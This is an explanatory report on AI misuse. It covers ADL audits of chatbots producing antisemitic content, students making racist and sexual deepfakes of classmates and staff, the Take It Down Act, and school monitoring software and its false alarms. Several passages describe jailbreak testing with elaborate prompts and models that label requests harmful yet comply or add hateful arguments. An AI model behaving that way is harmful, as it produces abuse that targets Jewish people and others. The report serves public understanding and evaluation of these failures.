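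Grok could evidently recognise an antisemitic claim when someone asked about it directly, so a lack of knowledge doesn't explain its failures elsewhere. Yong and Bach's reasoning models similarly labelled requests as harmful and then complied with them. Other models shared Grok's weakness. On average, the six models did worst at summarising documents, where some added arguments in support of a hateful theory.

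The score is a poor measure of how readily a model writes abuse, though. ADL gave credit for challenging bad ideas, so a model could lose points for summarising a hateful pamphlet accurately and without comment, which a researcher or moderator may want. The score combines this with a very different failure, inventing new arguments for the pamphlet. The anti-Zionist category is also open to dispute because, as Gizmodo points out, antisemitism and anti-Zionism are different. A model might score badly in that category because of how it handles a political argument about Israel.

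ADL designed the test to reflect ordinary users rather than "bad actors", so it doesn't measure resistance to jailbreaks either. But ADL found that some models would respond to fairly straightforward requests by writing antisemitic material, such as a video script about Jewish control of central banks. ADL warns that its results describe one moment and labels the index a beta version. Even so, a 59-point gap is too wide to blame on a few debatable summaries, and it suggests that Grok's problems with antisemitism didn't end when xAI removed the old instructions.

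An earlier ADL test, from March 2025, did not include Grok. ADL put 8,600 queries to each of four models. *Top AI models show anti-Jewish, anti-Israel bias* reports that Gemini did best and Llama worst, and that Claude and ChatGPT showed bias on questions about Israel. Claude ranked first in the later test and may have improved, but ADL had also changed the questions and the scoring.

ADL did use jailbreaks in a test of 17 open-weight models, published in December 2025 as *The Safety Divide*. Its researchers posed as malicious users and asked for material such as arguments for Holocaust denial. Israel National News reported that Microsoft's Phi-4 scored highest for how well its safeguards held, with 84 out of 100, and Google's Gemma-3 scored lowest, with 57. ADL concluded that people could "easily" manipulate such models. JTA's *ADL says bots can be tricked into antisemitism* (2025) objected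 that the prompts were long and elaborate, including one built around an invented family emergency. Ordinary people don't usually talk to chatbots this way, but they can copy an elaborate prompt, as they did with DAN, so the objection is less convincing as a defence of the models.

In a further test in March 2026, ADL asked Grok, ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude eight questions about antisemitism and the war with Iran, in English and in Persian, and compared 800 answers. All four chatbots rejected antisemitic claims less reliably in Persian, according to The Jerusalem Post's *ADL: World's top AI platforms ignore or deny antisemitism in Persian* (2026). When ADL used a derogatory Persian term that likens behaviour to that of Jews, the chatbots mostly answered in Persian as if the question were about international relations.

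Wei and colleagues' idea of mismatched generalisation would predict a gap like this if the developers had done most of their safety training in English. However, eight questions about one war are a narrow basis for judging a whole language, and the Persian web may contain different claims about Iran. The sourcing was also weak. ChatGPT gave nearly 300 links in its English answers and none in its Persian ones. Grok's sources included X accounts, one of them devoted to Star Trek and another apparently posing as the Ayatollah.

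## Students who use AI to abuse classmates and staff

Most people who misused Bing Image Creator and Grok were strangers to their targets. Students have also used AI to abuse people at their own schools, making racist videos of a principal and sexual pictures of girls. Their victims may have to see them at school the next day. Neither of the two best documented cases, in New York and Pennsylvania, seems to have involved a jailbreak.

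### The fake principal in Putnam County

In early 2023, three students at Carmel High School, north of New York City, posted deepfake videos on TikTok. In one, the principal of a nearby middle school appeared to shout racist slurs, say he hoped Black students would be shot, and announce that he was bringing a machine gun to school. In another, a member of the county sheriff's office appeared to threaten hangings.

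According to VICE News, the school authorities first heard about the videos on 12 February, and the school board issued a statement three days later. The board condemned the "blatant racism" and said that students had used AI to impersonate administrators and sheriff's staff. But Atlanta Black Star reported that the board didn't tell parents what was in the videos, so most didn't know that one contained a threat to shoot Black children. News 12 (2023) showed parents viewing the videos on 2 March, 18 days after the authorities first heard about them. Some said they would have kept their children at home if they had known.

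The board could quickly establish that the video of the principal was fake, but not whether the students behind it meant the threat. The sheriff's office considered their intent and decided they had broken no law, although a former prosecutor said the machine-gun line could arguably count as a terroristic threat. The schools stayed open without extra security. The district said it would deal with the students under its code of conduct but refused to say how. The parents' lawyer announced plans to sue, and the superintendent promised better communication and an anonymous reporting system.

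A few weeks later, a student in the neighbouring Mahopac district threatened teachers and Black students in a Snapchat group chat, without using AI. The superintendent told parents the same day. Police judged the threat wasn't credible, but the sheriff still sent extra officers to the middle school on Monday. Carmel could have done the same, but calling its videos fake may have made the threat in them seem less urgent.

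The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harm involving AI, lists the developer of the students' tool as unknown. News reports describe a voice dubbed over altered footage. If the students wrote the words themselves, the software only had to imitate the person, much as Tay's repeat function posted whatever a user typed. In that case, training chatbots to refuse racist requests would not have prevented the abuse, but it might have been prevented by a video or voice tool that checked whether the person being imitated had agreed.

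### Lancaster Country Day School

In 2023 and 2024, two 14-year-old boys at Lancaster Country Day School, a private school in Pennsylvania, turned ordinary photographs of girls into sexual deepfakes. The Lancaster County District Attorney's Office identified 60 victims, 48 of them students at the school and all but one under 18. Investigators found 347 pictures and videos in the boys' private chat on Discord, a messaging service. *Two private school boys get probation for using AI* (Scolforo, 2026) reports that the boys took the girls' faces from yearbooks, social media and video calls.

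The boys used an AI application that the district attorney's office did not name. The only obstacle the office described was a usage limit that made the boys wait before altering more pictures, which they got around by signing up again. Nothing in the office's account suggests that the application ever refused a request, so this was not a jailbreak, and better safety training for ChatGPT or Gemini would have made no difference.

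Other students found out in November 2023, when one of the boys apparently sent a picture to the wrong group chat. A student in the chat deleted it and removed him. That month the school also received an anonymous tip through Safe2Say Something, a state programme, naming a student who was rumoured to have AI-made nudes of others. The school did not report to ChildLine, Pennsylvania's child abuse hotline, until 4 June 2024, after receiving more information in May. The criminal investigation began because parents went to the police.

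Thirteen of the students and 18 parents are now suing the school in federal court. Bot Mutiny's *Lancaster Country Day School Sued Over AI Deepfake Images of Students* (2026) summarises their complaint of 23 November 2026. It alleges that the school's 2023 investigation involved little more than questioning the accused boy, who denied the accusation, and that staff did not examine any devices or warn the parents of possible victims. It also alleges that the boys kept making pictures until at least May 2024. If so, calling the police in November 2023 could have prevented some of them.

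The school denies that it neglected any legal duty. According to WHP 580's *School Seeks Dismissal of AI Deepfake Lawsuit* (2026), it argues that the tip also went to the state attorney general's office, which counts as law enforcement, and that the school sent that office its own findings in December 2023. The school's lawyer said the office could have investigated or passed the case to local police, but chose not to. This seems to conflict with the district attorney's statement that the school did not notify law enforcement at the time. If the school is right, the failure was wider than the lawsuit suggests, because a state agency had the same warning. According to WHYY's *AI photos showing girl students with nude bodies roil private school*, investigators did not seize a suspect's phone until August 2024.

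The plaintiffs are also suing up to ten AI companies that they can't yet identify. They allege that these companies lacked adequate age checks and content moderation, and failed to report child sexual abuse material. The lawsuit may reveal which application the boys used and whether it had any safeguards.

### What happened afterwards in Lancaster

More than 200 students walked out of the school in November 2024, FOX43 reported, and the school's leaders left. Prosecutors charged the boys that December. In March 2026, 28 months after the tip, both admitted making the pictures, and a judge gave each six months' probation and 60 hours of community service and barred them from contacting the victims. Downard (2026), in *Punishment handed down to Lancaster County teens who made AI-generated nude photos*, also reports $12,000 in restitution for counselling.

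The judge opened the normally private hearing to the public, and more than 100 students and parents came. Victims described having to identify their own faces in pornographic pictures for detectives. One said she had needed trauma therapy before she could walk around her neighbourhood. Another accused one of the boys of offering "fake empathy" to girls who confided in him before they knew he was involved. Several feared that the pictures would turn up again.

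The district attorney brought no charges against school staff. Pennsylvania required them to report child abuse, but the state's definition of abuse exempted harm done by one child to another. Staff had to report some offences regardless of the offender's age, but AI-made abuse pictures were not among them. The district attorney urged legislators to change this, and in November 2025 the state Senate unanimously approved a bill to do so (Downard, 2025, *Pa. bill closing 'gap' for AI-generated child sexual abuse materials*). But PCAR, a Pennsylvania coalition that supports victims, was still asking lawmakers to close the gap after the federal lawsuit began.

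Pennsylvania House Democrats, who are promoting a similar bill, say that two middle school students in Bucks County made sexual deepfakes of 12 girls in 2025 and that nobody reported this to the police either.

### Later cases in Pennsylvania, Tennessee and Sydney

At Radnor High School, also in Pennsylvania, a boy allegedly paid for an app from Apple's App Store and used it to make sexual images of five classmates. 404 Media obtained messages in which he boasted of spending $250 on it. He missed school the next morning, but the girls went in, and one texted her mother that his friends were defending him and denying what they had seen. Here again, the obvious place to intervene is the App Store rather than a chatbot's safety training. Apple decides which apps to carry, and removing one would affect far more students than a ban at a single school.

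Scolforo reports that three high school students sued xAI in Tennessee in March 2026, claiming that Grok's tools had turned their photographs into sexually explicit images. In response to other lawsuits over Grok, the company said it had tightened its protections. If the students' claims are true, better safeguards in a mainstream, general-purpose model could have prevented the harm.

In May 2026, Sydney Grammar School in Australia suspended a final-year student over an AI-made video of a Jewish classmate, which had circulated on social media. J-Wire's *Sydney Grammar suspends Year 12 student over alleged antisemitic AI video* (2026), citing the Daily Telegraph, says the video allegedly showed the boy reaching for coins scattered on the ground, a reference to the stereotype of Jewish greed. It is unclear whether the student had to get round an AI tool's refusal to make the video, but he might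 not have needed to, since a scene of someone picking up coins looks innocent.

### How common it is

The main American surveys mostly cover what young people have heard about deepfakes and whether they know anyone involved. The answers are useful for estimating how many schools have had to deal with deepfakes, but not for counting victims.

Thorn's *1 in 8 Teens Know Someone Targeted by Deepfake Nudes* (2025) comes closest to a count of victims. Thorn, a nonprofit that builds technology to protect children from sexual abuse, surveyed 1,200 people aged 13 to 20. One in eight said they personally knew someone who had been a target of deepfake nudes while under 18. Thorn's head of research told PBS that one in 17 said they had been targeted themselves. The second figure better indicates how many young people are affected, though it excludes victims who don't know about the pictures.

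There are probably many such victims. Education Week reported that among respondents who admitted making deepfake nudes, 27% said they had kept the images to themselves. More than half had shared them with friends or people at school, and over 30% had made images of minors. Few people are likely to admit this in a survey, so these percentages may be based on a small number of respondents.

An earlier survey (Thorn, 2024) used 2023 data from 1,040 children aged 9 to 17. About one in ten knew of friends or classmates who had made deepfake nudes of other children. The difference between that figure and the later survey's one in eight isn't evidence of growth, because the earlier question was about people who made the pictures, the later one was about people shown in them, and the age groups differed.

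The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), an American nonprofit that works on civil liberties online, ran nationally representative surveys about the 2023–24 school year. Its researcher Elizabeth Laird told Marketplace (2024) that 15% of high school students knew of a sexual deepfake of someone associated with their school. The figure was 39% for intimate images of any kind, real or fake. Common Sense Media (2026) cites a newer CDT figure of 12% for sexual deepfakes. One widely discussed picture can lead hundreds of students to answer yes, so a few well-known cases could greatly raise the percentage at a single school.

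CDT also asked about deepfakes in general, which would include videos like the one from Carmel. Forty percent of students and 29% of teachers knew of at least one depicting someone connected with their school, according to Education Week (2024). Adults are often targets of sexual deepfakes too. Among teachers who had heard of sexual deepfakes at their school, 43% said a staff member appeared in one and 58% said a student did, 404 Media reported.

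### When a victim tells the school

In autumn 2025, AI-made nude pictures of girls spread through a middle school in Louisiana, and some of the girls accused a boy of making them. The principal later told a disciplinary hearing that "kids lie a lot" and that a check at two o'clock had turned up no pictures. On the school bus the afternoon of the check, a 13-year-old victim saw the boy showing the pictures to a friend. Fortune (2025) reports that a video from the bus showed at least six students passing the pictures around.

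The girl slapped the boy and hit him again. After two classmates joined in, she punched and stamped on him. The school expelled her. The authorities charged two boys only after the expulsion, according to Education Week's *The Rise of Deepfake Cyberbullying Poses a Growing Problem for Schools* (2025).

No school can ignore an attack like that. But at the hearing, her lawyer rightly asked why a sheriff's deputy hadn't checked the boy's phone and why the school had let him ride the same bus. The school could easily have moved him to a different bus without deciding whether he was guilty. Finding no pictures at two o'clock was weak evidence that none existed, since students can delete or hide them in seconds.

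Two young women in Utah are suing the Davis School District over nude and fake photographs that boys at their high school allegedly shared. They allege that the principal told one of them and her parents not to "ruin these boys' lives", according to The Salt Lake Tribune's *In a Utah high school, boys shared nude and fake photos* (2026). The claim is unproven, but such a remark would hold the girl responsible for the future of the boys who had harmed her.

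These cases fit the findings of the Center for Democracy & Technology's *In Deep Trouble* (2024), which reported that schools focused on serious penalties and gave victims little support. Teachers and students also knew little about where victims could get help. In the survey, 71% of teachers said that students caught sharing sexual deepfakes had faced a police referral, expulsion or a suspension of more than three days, according to K-12 Dive. That figure covers only students who had been caught. In Lancaster and Louisiana, the problem arose earlier, when adults had to decide whether to take a report seriously.

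CDT has since written a model policy for school districts, which EdCal's *Survey* (2025) describes. Kristin Woelfel, a lawyer at CDT, told Education Week that a policy should include "who you report something like this to" as well as warnings about punishment. PCAR also wants schools to train staff and make arrangements with the police, child protection agencies and rape crisis centres before anything happens.

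### The Take It Down Act

The Take It Down Act, which President Trump signed in May 2025, makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including deepfakes. It also gives victims a way to get the images removed.

Since 19 May 2026, platforms have had to provide a way to report such images. They must remove an image and any identical copies within 48 hours of a valid request, according to Inside Privacy. The duty covers websites, apps and online services that provide a forum for material from users, according to Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026). A girl who finds a fake nude of herself on a social network can therefore ask the company to take it down without proving who made it or waiting for her school to finish an investigation.

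The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, enforces the removal rules. A platform that breaks them can face a civil penalty of $53,088 per violation. When enforcement began, FTC (2026) announced a website where victims can complain about platforms that ignore a valid request or offer no way to make one. The agency has sent warning letters, and by mid-June the law firm Orrick was describing enforcement as "in full swing". These steps are evidence of effort by the FTC, but they don't show how many pictures platforms have removed or how often they met the deadline.

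The Act would have done little for the girls in Lancaster during the first months, because the boys exchanged the pictures in a private chat, and a victim who doesn't know a picture exists can't ask anyone to remove it. In Louisiana, students passed pictures round on a bus, and a picture can reach everyone in a school within hours, well before the Act's 48-hour deadline for removal. The law is more useful later, when copies surface on public sites, which several of the Lancaster victims said they feared.

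It also covers only intimate images, so the principal impersonated in Carmel and the boy with the coins in Sydney would have to rely on a platform's own rules against hate or impersonation.

### Punishing offenders who are children

The Lancaster judge told the boys that if they were adults, they would probably be on their way to state prison. Instead, the court can expunge their case after two years if they stay out of trouble. The state attorney general's office defended this approach by pointing out that the juvenile system is meant to emphasise rehabilitation. That principle is sound for someone who was 14 at the time, but it understandably angers the victims, whose pictures may still be circulating after the offenders' records are gone.

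Prosecution achieved some things that a school could not. The court ordered the boys to stay away from the victims and to pay towards their counselling. It also let the girls describe the harm in front of the boys who had caused it, though the judge said he had heard neither boy apologise. With 60 victims and hundreds of pictures made over several months, it would have been hard to defend leaving the case entirely to a school's discipline code. A 13-year-old who makes one picture and shows it to nobody has also done something seriously wrong, but a felony charge seems a poor first response.

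Severe penalties can also discourage reporting. A student who expects a friend to be expelled or arrested has a reason to stay silent, and a school worried about its reputation has a reason to handle the case internally. Schools should still punish offenders, but they should protect the victim at once and decide the punishment separately. That way, they can move the offender out of the victim's class before agreeing on a penalty.

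Thorn found that most young people already understand that deepfake nudes are a form of abuse, so a lesson that only says they are wrong will tell many students nothing new. It also found that many were unclear about the legal and emotional consequences, which would be more useful to teach. Teachers could also discuss what students should do when a friend shows them a deepfake nude, since bystanders played a part in Radnor and on the Louisiana bus. None of these surveys tested whether such lessons reduce the number of offences.

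Adults need the training as well. Someone in Lancaster reported the rumour in November 2023, as a good lesson would recommend. But according to the families' complaint, a parent was the first to report it to the police, on 29 May 2024, six months later.

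## Monitoring software in American schools

Many American schools buy software that scans what students type on school laptops and accounts and alerts an adult when something looks dangerous. Gaggle, one of the suppliers, covers about six million students in roughly 1,500 districts, according to *‘Why does my boyfriend hit me?’*, an investigation by Bryan and Lurye (2025) for The Seattle Times and the Associated Press (AP). Its competitors include GoGuardian, Lightspeed Systems and Securly.

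Schools mostly want monitoring software to find students who are at risk of suicide or planning violence, but it also picks up racist jokes, bullying and questions to chatbots. OpenAI reviews some ChatGPT conversations itself, but monitoring software alerts people who know the student. It usually can't alert anyone when the student uses a private phone. Under England's official standards, AI products themselves should have logging and alerts, while the American monitoring companies sell monitoring as a separate product.

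### From a typed sentence to a phone call

A district that buys Gaggle gives the company access to students' school accounts. The software scans emails, documents, chat messages and calendar entries around the clock, even when a student logs in from a personal device. Gaggle's *Student Trust and Privacy Center* says in one place that the company doesn't monitor web browsers and in another that it monitors web activity in Chrome, Edge and Safari. The second statement is probably the current one, because Gaggle's *K-12 Online Safety Management Software* advertises web monitoring as part of the main product.

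By Gaggle's account, an alert goes through these stages:

1. The software looks for signs of self-harm, bullying, abuse or violence, using keywords and machine learning.
2. An employee reads the flagged item and the text around it, and dismisses it if it looks harmless.
3. If it looks worrying, a second employee judges how serious and urgent it is.
4. Gaggle emails the district's chosen contacts about less urgent cases and phones them if someone seems to be in immediate danger.
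5. If three attempts to reach a contact fail and a child's life appears to be at risk, Gaggle asks the police to check on the child.

The keywords are fairly broad. *Beyond the Classroom*, a law journal article, describes a list that includes profanity and references to drugs. Gaggle handles sexual images of children separately, reporting them to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, as federal law requires, and notifying the district without sending it the images. A student who saved a sexual deepfake of a classmate in a school account could trigger such a report.

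Gaggle says that about 0.0036% of the items it scans become incidents that an adult needs to know about, and that it contacts the police in about 0.41% of those incidents. At those rates, the 10 billion items that the company says it analysed in one school year would have led to 360,000 incidents and nearly 1,500 calls to the police. Those calls don't include alerts that schools pass to the police themselves, or alerts that go directly to a police officer stationed at a school, as in Volusia County, Florida.

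Lightspeed Systems' product scans browsers, social media, YouTube and online documents, and rates each risk as low, medium, high or imminent. The company's *Lightspeed Alert* describes automatic emails to school staff and a human review service that districts can add or switch off. The reviewers write a summary of any high risk. When they judge a threat imminent, for instance because a student has a plan and access to a weapon, they phone the school's contacts in order, then the police if nobody answers.

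Districts decide how their own staff respond to alerts. Under BPS101's *7:190-AP8 Lightspeed Alert Response Procedure*, low and medium alerts need no action. Principals look at the high alerts first and can close any that are harmless in context, for example if they know a class is writing crime stories.

GoGuardian advertises that its Beacon software scans searches, browsing, emails and documents. Beacon sorts signs of suicide risk into categories, from looking for help to active planning. GoGuardian's *Escalation Lists* explains that reviewers phone school staff only about verified active planning, and schools can choose to get emails about the rest. The reviewers don't call parents. But WHYY reported that in one Pennsylvania school district, the software could in some cases alert parents and the police, so who hears about an alert may vary by district.

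Securly gives each student a colour-coded wellness level based on the previous 60 days. It can also prompt a student to reconsider a harmful message before sending it. A separate service, Securly's On-Call, provides human analysts. Another product from Securly (2025) lets teachers see the individual prompts students type into AI tools and sends automatic alerts about dangerous ones.

### What 14 companies disclose

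In *School-Based Online Surveillance of Youth*, O'Daffer, Liu and Bloss (2025) searched procurement records and a directory of education technology for every company that sells this kind of monitoring to American schools. They found 14 and compared what the companies said on their websites.

Ten companies (71%) reported using AI to flag students' activity, and six (43%) reported having people review the flags. Twelve (86%) reported monitoring students round the clock, wherever they were. Five monitored at least some activity on students' own computers and phones, and six monitored some personal accounts. Only one published its prices.

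The figure for human review is probably too low. O'Daffer and colleagues list Gaggle and Securly among the companies without reviewers, but Gaggle claims that a person checks every alert, and Securly sells access to analysts. Adding both would bring the total to eight of 14, or 57%. The study also found that only two companies said they contact the police. It did not count Lightspeed, which says it does so when nobody answers. The researchers relied on the companies' websites, which are advertisements, and collected the pages between February and June 2024, so the services may have changed since.

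Round-the-clock monitoring matters most for students who have no computer of their own. O'Daffer and colleagues point out that a student from a poorer family who does everything on a school laptop is monitored far more than a classmate who has a private computer at home.

### What students ask AI on school devices

Securly has published the largest set of figures on what students type into AI tools at school. In November 2025 it began letting districts set rules for AI use, much as they already did for websites. If a student asks for something outside the rules, the tool deflects the request. For example, a student who asks for a finished assignment gets general information on the topic instead.

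Securly's *1.2 Million Student AI Conversations in 80 Days* (2026) covers nearly 1.2 million exchanges in more than 1,300 districts between 1 December 2025 and 20 February 2026. About 20% broke the districts' rules. Klein reports in *Real-Time Data Shows Exactly How Students Use AI on School Technology* (2026) that 95% of those were attempts to have AI do schoolwork. Games made up 2%, sexual content and firearms a little under 1% each, and hate, such as racism and antisemitism, about 0.5%.

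Half a percent of 20% is 0.1%, so hate came up in very roughly one exchange in a thousand, or about 1,200 exchanges. The category could include a student who wanted insults for a classmate and one who was researching Nazi propaganda, since software often confuses the two. The figures also don't measure how many students tried a jailbreak. Tammy Wincup, Securly's chief executive, told Klein that she expects students to test the limits and look for ways around them.

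Securly also marked about 2% of all exchanges, more than 24,000, as possible signs of violence, cyberbullying or self-harm. Most of these must have been counted separately from the exchanges that fell outside the rules, because only about 12,000 of those concerned anything other than schoolwork. In one marked exchange, a student asked for help writing an email to tell their mother about suicidal thoughts. Securly identified the student, and district officials learned of the risk.

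Only 0.4% of internet searches received the same mark. Students may confide more in a chatbot than in a search engine, but Wincup said it was too early to explain the gap. She noted that Securly had spent years refining its system for searches, while its work on AI was new. False alarms could therefore account for some of the difference.

These figures cover only Securly's customers, and Securly uses them to promote its product. Students who know the school can see their prompts may also save the worst ones for a private phone, so one in a thousand is a poor estimate of how often teenagers ask AI for hateful material. Securly's *2.25 Million Student AI Conversations in 138 Days* (2026) extends the data to 17 April and to 1,454 districts, but the larger sample has the same problems.

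The figures are more useful for showing which tools students use. ChatGPT accounted for 42% of the exchanges, Google's Gemini for 21%, and Securly's own chatbot for 28%. So even in districts that pay for school software, nearly two thirds of the exchanges depended on OpenAI's or Google's safety training.

### Why most alerts are false

The best public data on errors come from Lawrence, Kansas. The AP used a records request to analyse more than 1,200 incidents that Gaggle reported to the district over ten months (Lurye, 2025, *Schools are using AI to spy on students*). School officials had judged almost two thirds to be non-issues, and more than 200 of these false alarms came from homework. Gaggle flagged one student for editing a friend's college essay that contained the words "mental health".

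The school also called in students from a photography class because Gaggle had detected nudity in their pictures. The software had already deleted the pictures from their accounts, and a report quoted by EFF, a digital rights group, says even administrators couldn't see what it had flagged. Students who had kept copies showed that the flag was a mistake. The district later adjusted the settings.

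Gaggle says its employees check flagged items before it alerts a school. If they did so in Lawrence, both the software and the reviewers made these errors. As with the content filters described earlier, most flags can be wrong even when reviewers are careful, because real threats are rare.

Suppose students write a million messages and one in 10,000 contains a real threat. The software catches 90% of the threats and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless messages.

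| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real threats | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless messages | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |

Less than 1% of these flags point to a real threat. If the company cut its false alarm rate to 0.1%, there would still be about 11 false flags for each true one. The software would probably also miss more than ten threats, since software that flags less tends to miss more.

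Human reviewers can greatly improve these odds. If they dismiss 98% of the false flags and none of the true ones, the school receives 90 real alerts and about 200 false ones, so 69% of the alerts are false, close to the share in Lawrence. These rates are invented, because the companies don't publish theirs, but they show that reviewers could be right nearly all the time and still send a school mostly false alarms.

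Real threats may also be rarer than in the example. Gaggle's figure of 0.0036% means 36 incidents per million items. If only a third of those were genuine, as in Lawrence, the software would find 12 real problems per million. This estimate is rough because the two figures come from different years and places, and it excludes any threats that Gaggle missed.

A false alarm rate of two thirds may be acceptable. Staff in Lawrence still took about 400 incidents seriously, and district officials say Gaggle detected dozens of imminent threats of suicide or violence. A school counsellor in Vancouver, Washington, told Bryan and Lurye that even a minor alert was a chance to get to know a student. The harm a false alarm does depends on how adults respond, since a night in a cell is far worse for a student than a five-minute chat with a counsellor.

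### When an alert leads to the police

In August 2023, classmates of a 13-year-old girl in Tennessee teased her about her tan and called her Mexican. When one asked what she was doing on Thursday, she answered with a joke about killing Mexicans. They were using a chat function tied to their school email, which Gaggle monitored, and police arrested her the same morning. According to her parents' lawsuit against the school system, officers strip-searched her and didn't let her parents speak to her until the next day. A court ordered eight weeks of house arrest, 20 days at an alternative school and a psychological evaluation. The school district didn't respond to the AP.

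Her mother told Lurye that the comment was wrong and stupid, but that the context showed it wasn't a threat. Jeff Patterson, Gaggle's chief executive, said that the school hadn't used the product as intended and that he wished it had been "a teachable moment, not a law enforcement moment". He has a point, since people decided to arrest her and could have read the whole conversation first. Tennessee had also just passed a law requiring schools to report any threat of mass violence to the police immediately. But Gaggle sells to schools in states with such laws, so it can expect some of its alerts to lead to arrests.

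Chatbot prompts can have the same result. On 26 September 2025, a 13-year-old boy in DeLand, Florida, used a school device to ask ChatGPT how to kill a friend in class. Futurism's *13-Year-Old Arrested for Asking ChatGPT How to Kill His Friend* reports that Gaggle immediately alerted a school police officer, and that the boy said he was "just trolling". Deputies arrested him and booked him at the county jail. The date comes from a Volusia County sheriff's office statement cited by Suggest. This wasn't a jailbreak, because the boy asked openly. A refusal from ChatGPT would not have stopped the alert.

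An alert in the same county two weeks earlier looks more justified. FOX 35 Orlando's *2 Florida students accused of school threats blamed them on bullying* (2025) describes a 15-year-old who typed on a school laptop that he would bring a gun to school and shoot another student. Deputies detained him before he got on the bus home. He admitted writing the threat and said he was upset about being picked on. Officers had good reason to act quickly on a threat against a particular person. But the sheriff's office also posted a video of him in handcuffs on Facebook, which did nothing to protect the other student and could easily humiliate a boy who was already being bullied.

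Alerts about suicide can involve the police too. Officers in Polk County, Florida, told the school board that they had received nearly 500 Gaggle alerts over four years, which led to 72 involuntary hospitalisations, or about one for every seven alerts. They were made under the Baker Act, a state law that lets the authorities hold people for a mental health evaluation if they may harm themselves or others. Some of those evaluations may have saved lives, but Sam Boyd, a lawyer at the Southern Poverty Law Center, told Lurye that many children remember them as traumatic. The figures don't show how often a counsellor could have helped instead.

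### A joke the student deleted

Some products also capture text that the writer never sends. Gaggle gives the example of a student who typed about depression and suicidal thoughts into an AI chat, and says it raised an alert before the student submitted the message. The early warning could greatly help someone in that position.

*Public Schools' Eye of Sauron* (Dunn, 2026) describes how the same capability caused trouble for a student in Marana, Arizona. He was using a school laptop to draft an email to his English teacher about a bad grade, and his mother was advising him. He typed several jokes and deleted them. The last said that he would shoot up the school unless he got a better grade, and he read it aloud to her. The principal phoned her within an hour. She explained that it was a joke, and he had a clean disciplinary record, but the school suspended him. The family sued, and the case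 is before a state court.

The district uses Gaggle, GoGuardian and Securly, and warns students that it scans their email. Dunn accepts that schools can forbid offensive emails on school accounts, but thinks the student has a strong case. In 2021 the US Supreme Court ruled that schools have only limited power to punish what students say off campus, but it left them some room to act on threats against teachers or students. The district may therefore argue that it had to respond.

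The district was right to check, since nobody could tell from the sentence alone that it was a joke. The suspension was much harder to defend after the mother had explained. As Dunn argues, the boy showed the restraint that schools should teach when he decided not to send the message.

### The exposed records in Vancouver, Washington

Bryan and Lurye's investigation began with a routine request asking Vancouver Public Schools what kinds of content Gaggle flagged. The district accidentally sent links to almost 3,500 student documents without removing the names. No password protected the files, so anyone with a link could read them. The files included students' writing about suicide, addiction and eating disorders, as well as poems, college essays and role-play sessions with AI chatbots.

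The district apologised. Gaggle now requires a login to see a screenshot after 72 hours. It leaves the links open until then because staff often receive alerts on their phones late at night and need to respond fast. Speed matters in an emergency, but three days is a long time to leave a child's note about suicide without a password.

At least six students had written about being gay or transgender, or struggling with their gender, in documents that school officials could read. In Durham, North Carolina, an advocate told the school board that an alert about self-harm had revealed a student's identity to an unsupportive family. The board stopped using Gaggle in 2023, although surveys had found that most staff thought it was helpful.

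Between October 2023 and October 2024, Gaggle flagged nearly 2,200 students in Vancouver, about 10% of enrolment. At the district's arts school, it flagged about one in four. One student there had to see the principal about a short story with a mildly violent scene. If the software flags dark fiction, a school with many young writers will get more alerts, whether or not its students are in greater danger.

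Monitoring may also discourage students from looking for help. A girl in Oklahoma told the reporters that after learning about Gaggle, she stopped searching for anything personal on her school laptop, even questions about her period. Her father had found out about Gaggle only when privacy concerns led him to ask whether she could bring her own laptop to school, a request the district refused.

Patterson replied that school computers aren't the place for unlimited self-exploration, and that if a student's writing turns into a threat, "the school's going to be held liable". His argument is stronger for a student who has another computer at home. Many parents are torn, including one in Vancouver who was troubled by the leak but said she also wanted to avoid a school shooting or a suicide.

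### Whether monitoring works

No independent research has shown that monitoring software reduces suicide or violence among students. Bryan and Lurye cite a 2023 study by RAND, an American research institute, that found only "scant evidence" of either benefits or risks. EFF says the same study shows that the software may do more harm than good, which goes further than RAND's finding.

Gaggle says its alerts helped save the lives of 1,408 students who were planning or attempting suicide in the 2020–21 school year. According to EFF, the company claims 5,790 lives saved from 2018 to 2023, using a measure it designed itself. Counting all 1,408 students as saved assumes that each would have died without the alert, but most people who plan or attempt suicide do not die that way. Many of the students may still have badly needed help.

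Lightspeed claims that 74% of school shootings followed online signs that its product could have identified. Even if that is correct, the figure does not account for harmless students who post similar things. A product that flagged every teenager who mentioned a gun would find most future attackers, but it would also flag so many harmless students that its alerts would be useless to the police.

A better test would compare suicide attempts and violence in similar districts before and after some of them bought the software. It would have to be large, because such events are rare in any one district. Until someone does it, the evidence for benefits consists mainly of individual cases, some of them persuasive. A former superintendent near Seattle described a middle school student, possibly a victim of trafficking, who knew that staff would see anything Gaggle flagged and used the software to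 ask for help.

The usefulness of an alert also depends on the help that follows it. Vancouver agreed to pay $328,036 for three years of Gaggle, which Bryan and Lurye put at roughly the cost of one extra counsellor. Benjamin Boudreaux, a co-author of the RAND study, told them that more alerts won't improve suicide prevention in a school without enough counsellors. But one counsellor can't read what thousands of students write at night, so a counsellor and the software aren't simple substitutes.

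Evidence about abuse between students is even scarcer. The schools in Owasso, Oklahoma, received close to 1,000 Gaggle alerts in 2023–24, including 168 for harassment. That year a teenager there died by suicide after relentless bullying, and a federal investigation found that the district had shown "deliberate indifference" to some families' reports of sexual harassment. School staff who disregard parents' complaints may well disregard software alerts too.

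Monitoring also probably would not have caught the worst deepfake cases described earlier. The boys in Lancaster shared their pictures in a private Discord chat, and the students in Carmel posted theirs on TikTok. Software that monitors school accounts could have detected those pictures only if the students had used the accounts to make or store them.

### Students and campaigners go to court

In August 2025, nine current and former students sued the Lawrence district, alleging that its monitoring violated their privacy and the freedom of the student press. Several had worked on the school newspaper and worried that Gaggle could expose confidential sources. Administrators had agreed in 2024 to exempt student journalists, but the students allege that the district never honoured the agreement.

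The Lawrence school district denies violating anyone's rights. It signed a $162,000 contract with Gaggle in 2023 and let the contract end in the summer of 2025, according to the Lawrence Journal-World's *Lawrence school district ceases its use of student-monitoring software Gaggle*. A school board member had earlier defended the software, saying that "sometimes you have to look at the trade for the greater good".

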